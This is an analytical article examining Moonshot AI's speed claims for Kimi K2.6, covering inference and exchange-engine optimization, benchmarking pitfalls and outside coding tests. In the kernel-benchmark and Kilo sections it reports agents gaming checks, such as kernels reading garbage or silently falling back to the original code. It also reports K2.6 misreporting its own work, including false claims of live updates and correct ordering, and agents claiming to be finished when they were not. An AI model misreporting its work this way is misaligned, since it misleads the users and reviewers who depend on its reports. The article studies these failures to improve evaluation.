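Moonshot AI reports that K2.6 raised inference speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second in 14 iterations, a nearly 13-fold increase. The run took 12 hours and 4,000 tool calls. If progress had been even, each iteration would have taken about 50 minutes and 290 calls and increased speed by about 20%.

The 15 tokens per second came from the agent's own first version. If that version had run at 60 tokens per second, the same finished program would have been only about three times as fast. The comparison with LM Studio, an application for running language models on a personal computer, is more useful because other people wrote and tuned LM Studio. Moonshot says K2.6's program was about 20% faster, which would put LM Studio at about 161 tokens per second.

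The memory bandwidth needed to generate 193 tokens per second depends on the size of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, 0.8 billion parameters take up 1.6 gigabytes, and reading all of them 193 times a second requires about 309 gigabytes per second. Programs often store weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and faster but slightly less accurate. At 8 bits the requirement falls to 154 gigabytes per second, and at 4 bits to 77.

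Macs differ a lot in memory bandwidth. Apple's M4 chip has 120 gigabytes per second, the M4 Pro 273 and the fastest M4 Max 546. Dividing these figures by the size of the model gives the highest possible speed for each combination:

| Bits per parameter | Model size | Bandwidth needed for 193 tokens per second | Limit on M4 | Limit on M4 Pro | Limit on M4 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 GB | 309 GB/s | 75 tokens/s | 171 tokens/s | 341 tokens/s |
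| 8 | 0.8 GB | 154 GB/s | 150 tokens/s | 341 tokens/s | 683 tokens/s |
| 4 | 0.4 GB | 77 GB/s | 300 tokens/s | 683 tokens/s | 1,365 tokens/s |

These limits are approximate. Real 4-bit formats need some extra space, and a program can beat the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. But the table shows how much the missing details matter. At 4 bits, 193 tokens per second would be 64% of the limit on a plain M4, a good result for a program written overnight, but 14% on an M4 Max. At 16 bits on a plain M4, that speed would be impossible without a technique like guessing ahead.

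The text of Moonshot's post doesn't give the model of Mac, the precision of the weights or the LM Studio settings. If K2.6's program used 4-bit weights and LM Studio used 8-bit weights, it had half as much data to read, and a 20% lead would suggest that it was less efficient than LM Studio. If both used the same precision on the same machine, the lead is a real achievement.

Even then, K2.6's lead might not carry over to larger models. Its program takes 5.2 milliseconds per token (193 tokens per second), while LM Studio takes 6.2 (161 tokens per second). That time includes reading weights and fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the graphics processor. If the Mac was an M4 Max and both programs used 16-bit weights, reading would take 2.9 milliseconds in each, so K2.6's lead would come from about one millisecond less overhead. With a model ten times as large, reading would take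 29 milliseconds, and the same difference would make K2.6's program only about 3% faster. LM Studio also has to run many different models, whereas K2.6 could tailor its program to one.

Moonshot's post also doesn't specify what its 193 tokens per second measures, though it is presumably the speed of generating one short answer. oMLX's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Kimi-K2.6-Reasoning-Distilled-oQ6e*, a speed test that a user submitted for another model, lists the Mac's chip, memory, software version and context length. With 8,192 tokens of context, the Mac processed the prompt at 1,903 tokens per second but generated text at only 72.2. Generation slowed to 42.4 at the longest context, 128,000 tokens. Answering four requests at once raised the total from 73.7 to 178.5 tokens per second, although each user would have received text more slowly.

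A fast inference program also has to produce the right output. Leaving out part of a calculation saves time, and the text from a model this small may still look normal to a casual reader. A tester could catch such errors by running the same prompts through an established program and comparing the scores the two programs give each token. Moonshot doesn't mention such a check.

### Does Zig show that the model can generalize?

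Moonshot's claim of "out-of-distribution generalization" depends on K2.6 having seen little Zig in training, which outsiders cannot check without the training data.

Zig is uncommon, but there is plenty of Zig code online, including the source code of the database TigerBeetle and the terminal program Ghostty. In 2023, several programmers ported llama2.c, a short language-model inference program by Andrej Karpathy, to Zig. The methods for making inference faster are the same in any language, and K2.6 could have learned them from C++ and Python code, which is much more common. Some of the fastest code may not have been in Zig, because programs for a Mac's graphics processor normally use Apple's language, Metal. Moonshot doesn't say in its text whether K2.6 used the graphics processor.

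Using an agent to tune inference on a Mac wasn't new either. Willison reported in March 2026, a month before K2.6's release, that Dan Woods and other programmers were running automated research loops to find further speedups for large models on small machines.

The run is still good evidence that K2.6 can work in a language with relatively few examples. Zig has changed a lot between versions, so code that a model remembers often doesn't compile, and the agent must have corrected many of these errors. But that is a narrower ability than Moonshot's phrase suggests. A better test would be to run K2.6 on the same task several times each in Zig and C++. If it reached similar speeds in both with a similar number of tool calls, the choice of language would hardly affect its performance.

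### How a matching engine works

Suppose one seller on an exchange offers 5 shares at $10.02 and another offers 10 at $10.05. A buyer orders 8 shares at up to $10.05 each. The matching engine fills the order from the cheapest offer first, so the buyer gets 5 shares at $10.02 and 3 at $10.05, and the second seller has 7 left on offer. The list of waiting offers and bids for one product is its order book. The engine has to process orders for each book in sequence because each trade changes what the next order can get.

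Before matching the order, the exchange has to run risk checks on the buyer's account. The order could cost up to 8 × $10.05, or $80.40, so the exchange reserves that amount to keep the buyer from spending the same money twice. The trades end up costing $80.25, so the exchange then releases the remaining 15 cents and updates everyone's balance.

exchange-core divides this work among threads, parts of a program that can run at the same time on different processor cores. Each risk thread handles some of the accounts, and each matching thread handles some of the order books. An order passes from a risk thread to a matching thread, and its result then goes back for settlement. The threads communicate through the Disruptor, a Java library from the trading company LMAX. It works like a circular conveyor belt with a fixed number of slots. According to LMAX's *User Guide*, each consumer keeps a counter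 that records how far along it has got, and a later stage waits until the earlier stages' counters have passed the next message.

### Thirteen hours on exchange-core

Moonshot says K2.6 tried 12 optimization strategies in 13 hours and used flame graphs to find the slow parts. To make a flame graph, a profiling tool interrupts the program many times a second and records which function is running and which functions called it. Each function appears as a bar whose width is proportional to its share of the samples. If a function takes up 30% of the samples, removing it would make the program at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. The agent also used allocation flame graphs, which show the code that creates the most new data in memory. Java later has to clean up discarded data, which can briefly pause the program.

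K2.6 changed the engine from four matching engines and two risk engines to two and one. Moonshot gives two results, in millions of transactions per second:

| Measure | Before | After | Gain Moonshot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medium" throughput | 0.43 | 1.24 | 185% |
| "Performance" throughput | 1.23 | 2.86 | 133% |

The gains match the speeds after rounding. Moonshot doesn't define the two measures in the text, describe the server, or separate the effect of the new thread arrangement from that of the other changes. For scale, Jane Street's *How to Build an Exchange* describes a trading system whose components can each handle about 500,000 messages per second, so even the slower of the two starting speeds was close to what a professional firm needed.

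The missing latency figures are a bigger problem. An engine can often raise its throughput by collecting orders into large batches, but this increases latency, the time one order takes. According to its documentation, the project's priority is the average latency of moving an order. In the published benchmark for exchange-core, the slowest order took 45 microseconds at a million operations per second but 1,900 at seven million. If K2.6 more than doubled the throughput but made each order take ten times as long, many trading venues would reject the change.

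### How fewer threads can be faster

Halving the number of matching and risk threads can speed the engine up if the threads compete for processor cores. When configured for the highest speed, an idle Disruptor thread repeatedly checks for the next message instead of sleeping, which LMAX calls busy spinning. The thread reacts almost at once, but it keeps a core fully occupied while it waits. LMAX recommends this method only when there are fewer of these threads than physical cores.

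Suppose the server has four cores and the engine has six spinning threads. At least two threads are always waiting for a core, and one of them may hold the message that the others need while they keep spinning and using up the cores. If the operating system takes four milliseconds to run the waiting thread, an engine receiving a million orders per second falls 4,000 orders behind. With three threads, all of them can run at once, and one core is left for the rest of the system.

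LMAX's *Concurrent Sequencing* (2012) reports an extreme example of this. A user ran the same Disruptor test three times with more busy threads than available cores and got 1,772, 20,000,000 and 56 operations per second. The cause was one method of coordinating several threads that write to the same buffer. After a redesign, the test ran at a steady 6.4 to 6.9 million operations per second on a two-core laptop.

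Extra threads can slow a program down even when there are enough cores. The Disruptor delivers every message to every consumer in a stage, so each of four matching threads has to read every order, including those for books it doesn't handle. Threads that write to the same place also have to coordinate. In LMAX's tests with only one thread writing, the Disruptor handled about 81 million messages per second in its single-writer setting and 29 million in the setting that allows several writers.

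Busy spinning may also have led K2.6 to suspect that there were too many threads. A spinning thread looks fully occupied in a processor flame graph, but its wide bar belongs to the waiting function. An engineer who saw such bars in several matching threads would suspect that some of the threads were unnecessary.

### Was the engine near its limits?

Figures in exchange-core's documentation don't support Moonshot's claim that the engine was "already operating near its performance limits" when K2.6 began. The documentation lists 5 million operations per second on an Intel Xeon X5690, a processor from 2011. K2.6's best result is 57% of that, and the faster of Moonshot's starting speeds is 25%.

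The two tests may have been quite different. The project's benchmark uses a single order book with about 1,000 waiting orders, which fits easily into a processor's fastest memory. Of its 3 million messages, 82% move an existing order to another price, and only about 6% lead to a trade. An engine with thousands of order books and millions of accounts has to fetch data from slower memory much more often. The documentation's target for a market that large is more than a million operations per second. One of Moonshot's starting speeds is above that target, and the other is below it.

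It's possible, then, that the engine was near the limit of what its original settings allowed on Moonshot's server. If the project had chosen four matching threads and two risk threads for a larger machine, part of K2.6's gain came from correcting settings that didn't suit the server. That is useful work, but it is easier than speeding up a well-tuned engine. The project was also not under active development. Ecosyste.ms' *exchange-core* dates the code repository to August 2018 and, as of early 2025, its last change to October 2023.

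Moonshot doesn't appear to have published the modified engine or the Zig program, and nobody seems to have published a replication of either run. Coverage such as an article on DEV Community repeats the figures from the launch post.

Outsiders could still test a good part of the exchange-core claim. The original code is free to use, comes with a throughput test that starts with one command, and lets the user set the number of matching and risk engines. Someone could rerun the test on the unmodified code with two matching engines and one risk engine. If that alone more than doubled throughput, the 4,000 changed lines contributed little, but if it made no difference, they mattered more.

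### What a sound speed claim needs

Most recent research on this kind of work deals with kernels, which here means small programs that carry out one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Researchers have had to develop careful measurement methods because agents often find ways to score well without doing the work.

A program's measured speed varies even when nobody changes the code. Other software interrupts it, a laptop slows down as it heats up, and Java programs run slowly at first because Java compiles the busiest code while the program runs. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimize kernels for different processors, discards 10 warm-up measurements and then takes 50. Each measurement repeats the kernel until it has run for at least 10 milliseconds. On Linux the benchmark also restricts the program to particular hardware, and it gives the new version the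 same settings as the original. It reports the fastest of the 50 measurements, which is reasonable for a calculation because interruptions only make it slower, but for a trading engine the slowest measurements matter too.

If Moonshot tested exchange-core with the project's usual 3 million messages, the final run at 2.86 million per second lasted about one second. One garbage-collection pause could noticeably change such a short measurement. The 133% gain is probably too large to be noise, but the 20% lead over LM Studio is less certain without repeated measurements.

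Finding out how often the agent would produce a program that fast would take several complete runs of the agent, not repeated timings of the finished program. Even careful researchers often stop at one run because long runs are expensive.

The choice of baseline can affect a reported speedup more than anything else. *KernelShift* has agents start from a simple reference kernel that doesn't use the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once, so a large gain is easy. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) uses a much harder baseline, FlashAttention-3, which human experts wrote for NVIDIA's Hopper processors. An agent called KernelSeek started at 0.009 times the speed of the expert version. It reached 0.96 times after 21 hours and 1.13 times after 68, including an idle gap of nearly 27 hours. Its final kernel was about 125 times as fast as its first, but only 13% faster than the expert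 version. The 13-fold gain in the Zig run is also measured from the agent's own starting point, while the 20% lead is measured against existing software, LM Studio.

KernelSeek also had help from people, who intervened 40 times. Another agent in the study had more tools and reference material. It reached 0.48 times the expert speed after 44.7 hours and didn't improve in the next 98 steps. Each agent ran only once, so luck could explain part of the difference between them.

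Hacker News commenters discussed a later optimization run, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max worked on a kernel for 35 hours. On the same task, K2.6 made the kernel 5 times as fast, GLM 5.1 (another Chinese model) 7.3 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 times. One commenter made the same objection bluntly, saying that a company could release a model without the basic optimizations, have the model speed itself up 20 times and then declare it superior. That would inflate the multiples, but the ranking would still be a fair comparison if every model started from the same slow kernel.

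Finally, the faster program has to do the same job as the original. *A 104x (?) Speedup on KernelBench* (2026), from the startup Wafer, describes how the company's agent combined three steps of a neural network into one kernel that seemed to run 104 times as fast as the original. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, yet it passed every check until Wafer added one for determinism, which requires the same input to always give the same output. *KLineage* (2026) reports kernels that failed to run. The code around them caught the error and, without reporting it, returned the answer from the original program, so the test measured the original's speed. To address problems like these, *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, added more varied random inputs. It also changed the size of some tasks, because a kernel with too little work spends most of its time starting up.

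The engineer Elliot Arledge compared K2.6 with its successor on a hard set of kernel problems, published the full logs and concluded that the newer model was "more honest but not more capable", according to The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*. This suggests that K2.6 sometimes reported speedups that weren't genuine, although it doesn't show that this happened in Moonshot's demonstrations.

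exchange-core would be easy to check because its matching and risk operations are deterministic. A tester could send the same 3 million messages through the old and new engines and compare every trade and every final balance. A single difference would reveal an error or a changed rule. The project also has its own unit, stress and consistency tests. Moonshot doesn't report the results of any of these for the modified engine.

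### Moonshot's 24-hour kernel test

In July 2026, for the release of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI ran a test with a much better design. It gave each of several models up to 24 hours in an identical sandbox to measure, rewrite and speed up GPU kernels. The four tasks covered Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which are both components of K3's architecture, and a version of another attention method with unusually large internal dimensions. The models worked on NVIDIA's H200, according to Kimi's launch post, and on a processor from a vendor that Moonshot doesn't name.

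K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 5.5. Compared with the two K2.6 runs, Moonshot disclosed more about the conditions:

| | Zig run | exchange-core run | K3 kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | a Mac, model not stated | not stated | NVIDIA H200 and an unnamed second processor |
| Time | over 12 hours | 13 hours | up to 24 hours for every model |
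| Compared with | its own first version and LM Studio | the original engine | four other models |
| Check on results | not stated | not stated | numerical tolerance |
| Attempts | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The numerical tolerance limits how far a kernel's results may differ from the correct ones. Moonshot says most of the models took small "precision shortcuts" in some attempts but stayed within the tolerance. That rule is sensible, and stating it lets readers judge the results. Similar shortcuts could explain the Zig program's lead over LM Studio, a comparison for which Moonshot stated no tolerance.

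A third party evaluated Fable 5, the closest competitor, so the sandboxes may not have been identical. Some of Fable 5's results may also include "fallback", in which a different model takes over a request. Moonshot AI notes that this happened on 35% of the tasks when it tested Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon and may have lowered the model's score. Moonshot AI also had to reset the speed thresholds for that benchmark's GPU tasks because it used a different NVIDIA processor from the official one. The same speed can be good on one chip and poor on another, which is why omitting the Mac model matters so much.

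K3 also had an advantage because Moonshot designed both Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. The company may well have trained the final model on some of that code, while its competitors could have seen little of it. Moonshot could have tested this by adding kernels from other companies' models and checking whether K3 kept its lead.

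## What outside tests found about Kimi K2.6 on long coding tasks

Moonshot described one run of each demonstration. Outside testers have given K2.6 hundreds of tasks, some several times, and it failed most. None of these tests repeats a demonstration, so they measure how well K2.6 handles long jobs in general but can't show whether Moonshot's reports are true.

### Three attempts at each task

*Kimi K2.6(Kimi for Coding)* reports a test on 151 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. K2.6 ran in Moonshot's own harness, kimi-cli, and attempted each task three times. It solved 54 tasks at least once but only 32 all three times. Of its 453 attempts, 126 (28%) succeeded, and all 126 solutions also passed a stricter check.

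The 32 reliable tasks account for 96 successes, which leaves 30 for the other 22 tasks. K2.6 must therefore have solved eight of those twice and 14 once. It never solved the remaining 97.

K2.6 could do some tasks almost every time and others not at all, and luck mattered for a smaller group in between. With a 28% chance on every task, it would have solved about 94 tasks at least once and only three every time.

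A single showcased run can't show how reliably K2.6 solves a task. If a company published one successful attempt from each of the 54 solved tasks, all 54 would look equally convincing, even though K2.6 failed two of its three attempts on 14 of them. A success that nobody selected is still informative, because when one attempt at a task succeeded, another attempt at the same task succeeded 83% of the time.

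K2.6's success rate also varied a lot, both within and between projects. It solved 13 of 25 tasks from Open Library, a web application, but none of the five in one group of those tasks. It solved none of five tasks from the music server Navidrome and one of ten from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Both are written in Go, but so is the security scanner vuls, where K2.6 solved 15 of 24 tasks, so the programming language alone doesn't explain the failures. A good result on one project only weakly predicts the result on another.

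The 28% success rate is less than half the 58.6% that Moonshot reports for SWE-Bench Pro. The outside test used a different harness and only some of the benchmark's tasks, which may have been harder than average. Moonshot averaged its score over ten runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Tasks with limits of 90 minutes to ten hours

Most SWE-Bench Pro tasks are much smaller than a compiler. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Moonshot reports 66.7% for K2.6, most attempts take less than 20 minutes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used the same harness, Terminus-2, for 46 longer tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or speeding up a database, and K2.6 solved none of them.

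Each task has several parts, and a grading program gives each part a score from 0 to 1. The overall score is the weighted average:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *r* is the score for a part and *w* is its weight. A task counts as solved if *R* is at least 0.95. With four equally weighted parts, an agent that gets 1 on three and 0.6 on the fourth scores 0.9 and fails. Hidden tests determine most of the score.

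K2.6 averaged 0.25 and came close on five tasks. Its best score was 0.94, for a program that generates inputs to run as much of another program's code as possible, followed by 0.90 for scheduling cheap cloud computers and 0.89 for speeding up a simulation of gravity. In all three tasks, the agent can measure its results and keep improving them, much as it did in the Zig and exchange-core runs. Moonshot may have chosen its demonstrations from the kind of work K2.6 does best.

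The benchmark allowed only 90 minutes, and K2.6 was slow. It took an average of 188 steps per task, or about one every 30 seconds, compared with one tool call every 11 seconds in the Zig run. A step can contain more than one command, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable. With a faster server, K2.6 might have solved a few tasks. But when it stopped on its own before time ran out, its average score was only 0.11, so the time limit doesn't explain those failures. Li and colleagues ran each model once per task. Seven of the 15 authors are affiliated with Tencent, which makes competing models.

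*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later doubled the limit to three hours and expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks. Across 15 models, including K2.6, 42% of successes came after the first hour and 21% after the second, so a short test does underestimate what agents can do. K2.6 took an average of 123 minutes per task to respond to 192 calls, or 39 seconds for each. At that speed, 4,000 calls would take about 43 hours. Moonshot must have had a much faster server for the Zig run, or K2.6 must have written much shorter replies or made several tool calls in each.

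SWE-Marathon, the benchmark that includes a C compiler, comes closest to the demonstrations in length. Desai and colleagues ran K2.6 in both Kimi Code CLI and Terminus 2. They grouped the Kimi Code CLI runs by each run's longest streak of identical tool calls. The pass rate fell from 10.3% in the group with the shortest streaks to zero in the group with the longest. K2.6 was the only model they tested in Kimi Code CLI, so its overall success rate there was at most about 10%.

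The study also found that all 71 scored Terminus 2 runs in which the harness compacted the history into a summary failed, while 8.9% of the others passed. These figures cover seven models and don't prove that compaction causes failures, since agents need more of it when a task is going badly. But K2.6 has to compact sooner than several competitors because its context window is about a quarter the size of theirs.

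Extra steps don't always help. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests work in desktop programs rather than coding, K2.6 solved 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100. It could take up to 300 steps, but it solved only 13 more tasks after step 100 and none after step 200. This may be because desktop work usually has no test suite to show the agent what is still wrong.

### Kilo's workflow service

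The best outside evidence of specific faults in K2.6's programs, which benchmark scores don't show, is a comparison that the software company Kilo ran on the day of the model's release. *We Gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 the Same Workflow Orchestration*, by Darko from Kilo, describes how each model built the same program from a 1,042-line specification. Kilo makes a free coding assistant and sells access to the models people use with it. It benefits when readers try new models, but it offers both Claude and Kimi, so it has no obvious reason to favor one.

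The program, FlowGraph, runs jobs that have several steps, such as collecting a day's payments, charging customers and sending receipts. Other programs, called workers, request steps to carry out. FlowGraph gives the worker a lease, which reserves the step for a limited time. If the worker crashes, the lease expires and FlowGraph offers the step to another worker.

Both models worked without help in Kilo's harness. They had to install the program's dependencies, run its tests and fix any failures before finishing. Claude wrote 31 tests and K2.6 wrote 20. Each model's program passed all of its own tests, and both models reported that the work was complete. Kilo then read the code and tried situations that the tests hadn't covered. It found one definite bug in Claude's program and six faults in K2.6's:

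- FlowGraph should offer the most urgent step first, but K2.6's program sorted steps only within each job. With two jobs waiting, it handed out a step with priority 10 before one with priority 100.
- A user who watches a job should see past events and then new ones as they happen. K2.6's program showed the past events and then nothing. K2.6 had written code for live updates but never connected it.
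- A worker could report success after its lease had expired.
- One error message had the wrong code, 404 instead of 409.
- The program rejected some kinds of input that the specification allows.
- The command to build the finished program failed on a clean copy.

A test in which one worker claims a step and completes it promptly would not reveal the expired-lease fault. The fault appears when, for example, a worker claims the step that charges customers, then loses its connection for ten minutes. FlowGraph counts this as a failed attempt and schedules another. When the first worker reconnects and reports success, K2.6's program accepts the report, because it checks for expired leases when a worker asks for more time but not when the worker reports a result.

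K2.6 also described its own work incorrectly. It wrote in the user instructions that updates would be live, and in its final summary that steps were ordered correctly across all jobs. Someone who read only these two documents and the test results would have had no reason to look for either fault.

Kilo gave Claude 91 points out of 100 and K2.6 68. The scores depend on how Kilo weighted each part. Each model also built the program only once, so another attempt by K2.6 might have had different faults. The faults are better evidence than the scores because Kilo identified the code that caused each one.

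K2.6's run cost $0.67 and Claude's cost $3.56. The $2.89 saved would pay for about three minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, and fixing six faults takes much longer. A cheaper model can still make sense for a prototype, where the faults may not matter.

The coding tests, side by side:

| Test | Limit | Harness | Attempts per task | K2.6's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | not given | kimi-cli | 3 | 54 solved at least once, 32 every time | *Kimi K2.6(Kimi for Coding)* |
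| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 46 tasks | 90 minutes | Terminus-2 | 1 | none solved; average score 0.25 | Li and colleagues |
| SWE-Marathon, 20 tasks | 2 to 10 hours | Kimi Code CLI | 5 | at most about 10% of attempts | Desai and colleagues |
| FlowGraph, one program | none given | Kilo CLI | 1 | 68 of 100 points; six faults | Darko from Kilo |

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons" for them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need rather than the time the model takes. People often compare time horizons with the duration of long runs like Moonshot's, but the two measure different things.

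METR first finds out how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes people, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

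When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For example, a hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A model with a four-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes people four hours. On a slow server it might need ten hours, but its horizon would be the same. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 10-, 12- and 13-hour runs that Moonshot reported therefore don't mean that K2.6 has a horizon that long.

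The time a person would need for Moonshot's compiler task would be more relevant. If a student needs about 240 hours to write a SysY compiler, the task is far longer than METR can measure reliably, since METR considers horizons above 16 hours too uncertain with its current tasks. But one success doesn't establish a 50% success rate. The hypothetical model above would still complete about one 240-hour task in 61, so it could produce an impressive demonstration with enough attempts.

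A model's time horizon also doesn't show whether it will succeed on a particular task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. K2.6's three attempts at the SWE-Bench Pro tasks had a similar pattern, though with far more tasks that it never solved.

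METR, which doesn't try to cover every model, measured the time horizon of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 but had not listed one for K2.6 by August 2026. Like the SysY compiler project, METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Even a measured horizon for K2.6 would therefore probably overestimate how well it would do on an ordinary company project of the same length.

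### Government tests and other measurements

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of K2.6, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a rough upper limit. The report concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. K2.6 was already available in June, so it was probably no better than GPT-5.2 overall. Moonshot compares K2.6 with the newer GPT-5.4 and reports that K2.6 slightly beat it on SWE-Bench Pro.

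In CAISI's tests, open-weight models also came closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about 6 points. The gap was about 36 points on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language and has to pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% there and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, had almost the same pattern. PortBench may just be harder, or the open-weight models may have learned more from public tasks. Either would be a reason for caution about K2.6's SWE-Bench Pro score, although CAISI's table doesn't include K2.6.

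Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives K2.6 a score of 27 on version 4.3 of its index, according to the hosting company Doubleword. The index combines many abilities, so the score is limited evidence of how K2.6 performs on work that lasts hours. Doubleword has retired K2.6 and recommends GLM 5.3 instead.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark designed for very long runs. It has 34 tasks, one of which is to rewrite the version control program Git in Zig. Agents get up to 20 hours for each task and attempt it five times. The results include the average, best and worst scores from the five attempts. Moonshot's demonstrations give the equivalent of one of those scores, and readers can't tell whether it is the average, the best or the worst.

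### K2.7 Code and Moonshot's newer models

Moonshot announced K2.7 Code on June 12, less than two months after K2.6, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot mainly advertised its efficiency, claiming it used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6. In the tests by Li and colleagues, K2.7 Code used 17% fewer tokens in total, 8.5 million per task compared with 10.3 million for K2.6. The two figures are compatible because most tokens in a long run come from resending the conversation to the model with each call, not from new reasoning. The number of steps per task hardly changed, from 188 to 183, and the cost per task fell from $9.94 to $8.67.

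K2.7 Code solved three of the 46 tasks, while K2.6 solved none. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if two equally good models had three successes between them, K2.7 Code would have all three about 12% of the time. The models differed more clearly in how far they got before stopping early. K2.7 Code averaged 0.51 when it stopped early, compared with K2.6's 0.11, and it stopped at 0.92 on one database task, just short of a pass. The newer model seems more likely to stop when the work is nearly finished, though it still misjudges the last part. Arledge's comparison on kernel problems fits these results fairly well, since it found K2.7 Code more honest but no more capable.

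Kimi K3 made a larger gain, solving 17 of the 77 tasks in the three-hour test by Li and colleagues. That placed it third among the 15 models, ahead of K2.6 but well behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 37, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 32. K3 had the highest average of any model on tasks involving systems, performance and security. It cost about $32 per task, compared with $397 for GPT-6 Astra.

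The gap was wider in *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build 17 software projects from scratch. K3 completed five. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 or 12, depending on the harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 or 11. K3 took 13 hours and 35 minutes for the whole set, while the leading combination of model and harness took 4 hours and 13 minutes, so longer runs again didn't mean more ability. The scoring is strict, and most failed projects still passed at least 90% of their hidden tests.

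K3 did better as part of a pair. In Kilo's *Kimi K3 + Grok 4.5 Built the Same Database*, K3 planned a small database and Grok 4.5 wrote it. The result passed 64 of 65 checks and survived every simulated crash. A database that Claude Opus 5 planned and wrote alone did the same, at about 25 times the price. We can't separate K3's contribution from Grok's. Kilo wrote its crash tests before either system started, so they are a stronger test than the models' own.

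CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 in preliminary cybersecurity tests. These results all came before Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro in late October, so the gap with the leading American models may now be smaller, although OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.

### Reviewing hours of unattended changes

Someone has to decide whether to accept an agent's work. Some of the warnings about this in VentureBeat's report came from companies that sell related products, but the outside tests support part of the warnings. In the three-hour benchmark, the harness checks the work whenever an agent claims to have finished and sends it back if the check fails. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed, so an agent's claim to have finished is clearly not a reason to skip the review. The 92% is a share of claims,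 not runs, and some agents made dozens of claims in a single run.

One reader of Kilo's blog also complained that weaker models "always claim to be finished" and to have tested everything, when a closer look shows they haven't. This is one person's opinion, and nobody seems to have published a study of how long people take to review or undo a run like Moonshot's.

K2.6 changed more than 4,000 lines of exchange-core. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need roughly 13 hours or more to check them, as long as the run itself. A SysY compiler of 15,000 lines would take about 50 hours to review, five times as long as K2.6 spent writing its compiler. The reviewer also has no human author to ask why the code was written that way. The agent can give an explanation, but it may have lost its original reasoning when its context was compacted.

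Kilo's approach is more practical than reading that much code line by line. It went through the specification, found the requirements that no test covered, and tried each one, which revealed that K2.6's program handed out steps in the wrong order. This works only if somebody has written a detailed specification. For exchange-core, a reviewer could instead compare the output of the old and new engines, then read only the code whose faults the comparison might miss, such as the code that coordinates threads.

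Undoing an agent's work can be harder than reviewing it. If the agent saves a snapshot after each change, the reviewer can find where a fault began by testing the middle snapshot, discarding the half that can't contain the faulty change, and repeating. Seven tests are enough for 100 snapshots. But this requires a test that reveals the fault, and later changes may depend on the faulty one. For example, if K2.6 had made a mistake when it rearranged exchange-core's threads in the third hour, removing that change could invalidate the speed measurements behind ten hours of later decisions.

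Snapshots also help when an agent damages its own work. In 65 runs of the three-hour benchmark, mostly in games and puzzles, the final score was noticeably lower than the score after 30 or 60 minutes. In many of these runs, the agent had produced a better version two hours before the final one. A harness that tests the work every half hour and keeps the best version would avoid much of this loss, though it would have to run the tests a few more times.
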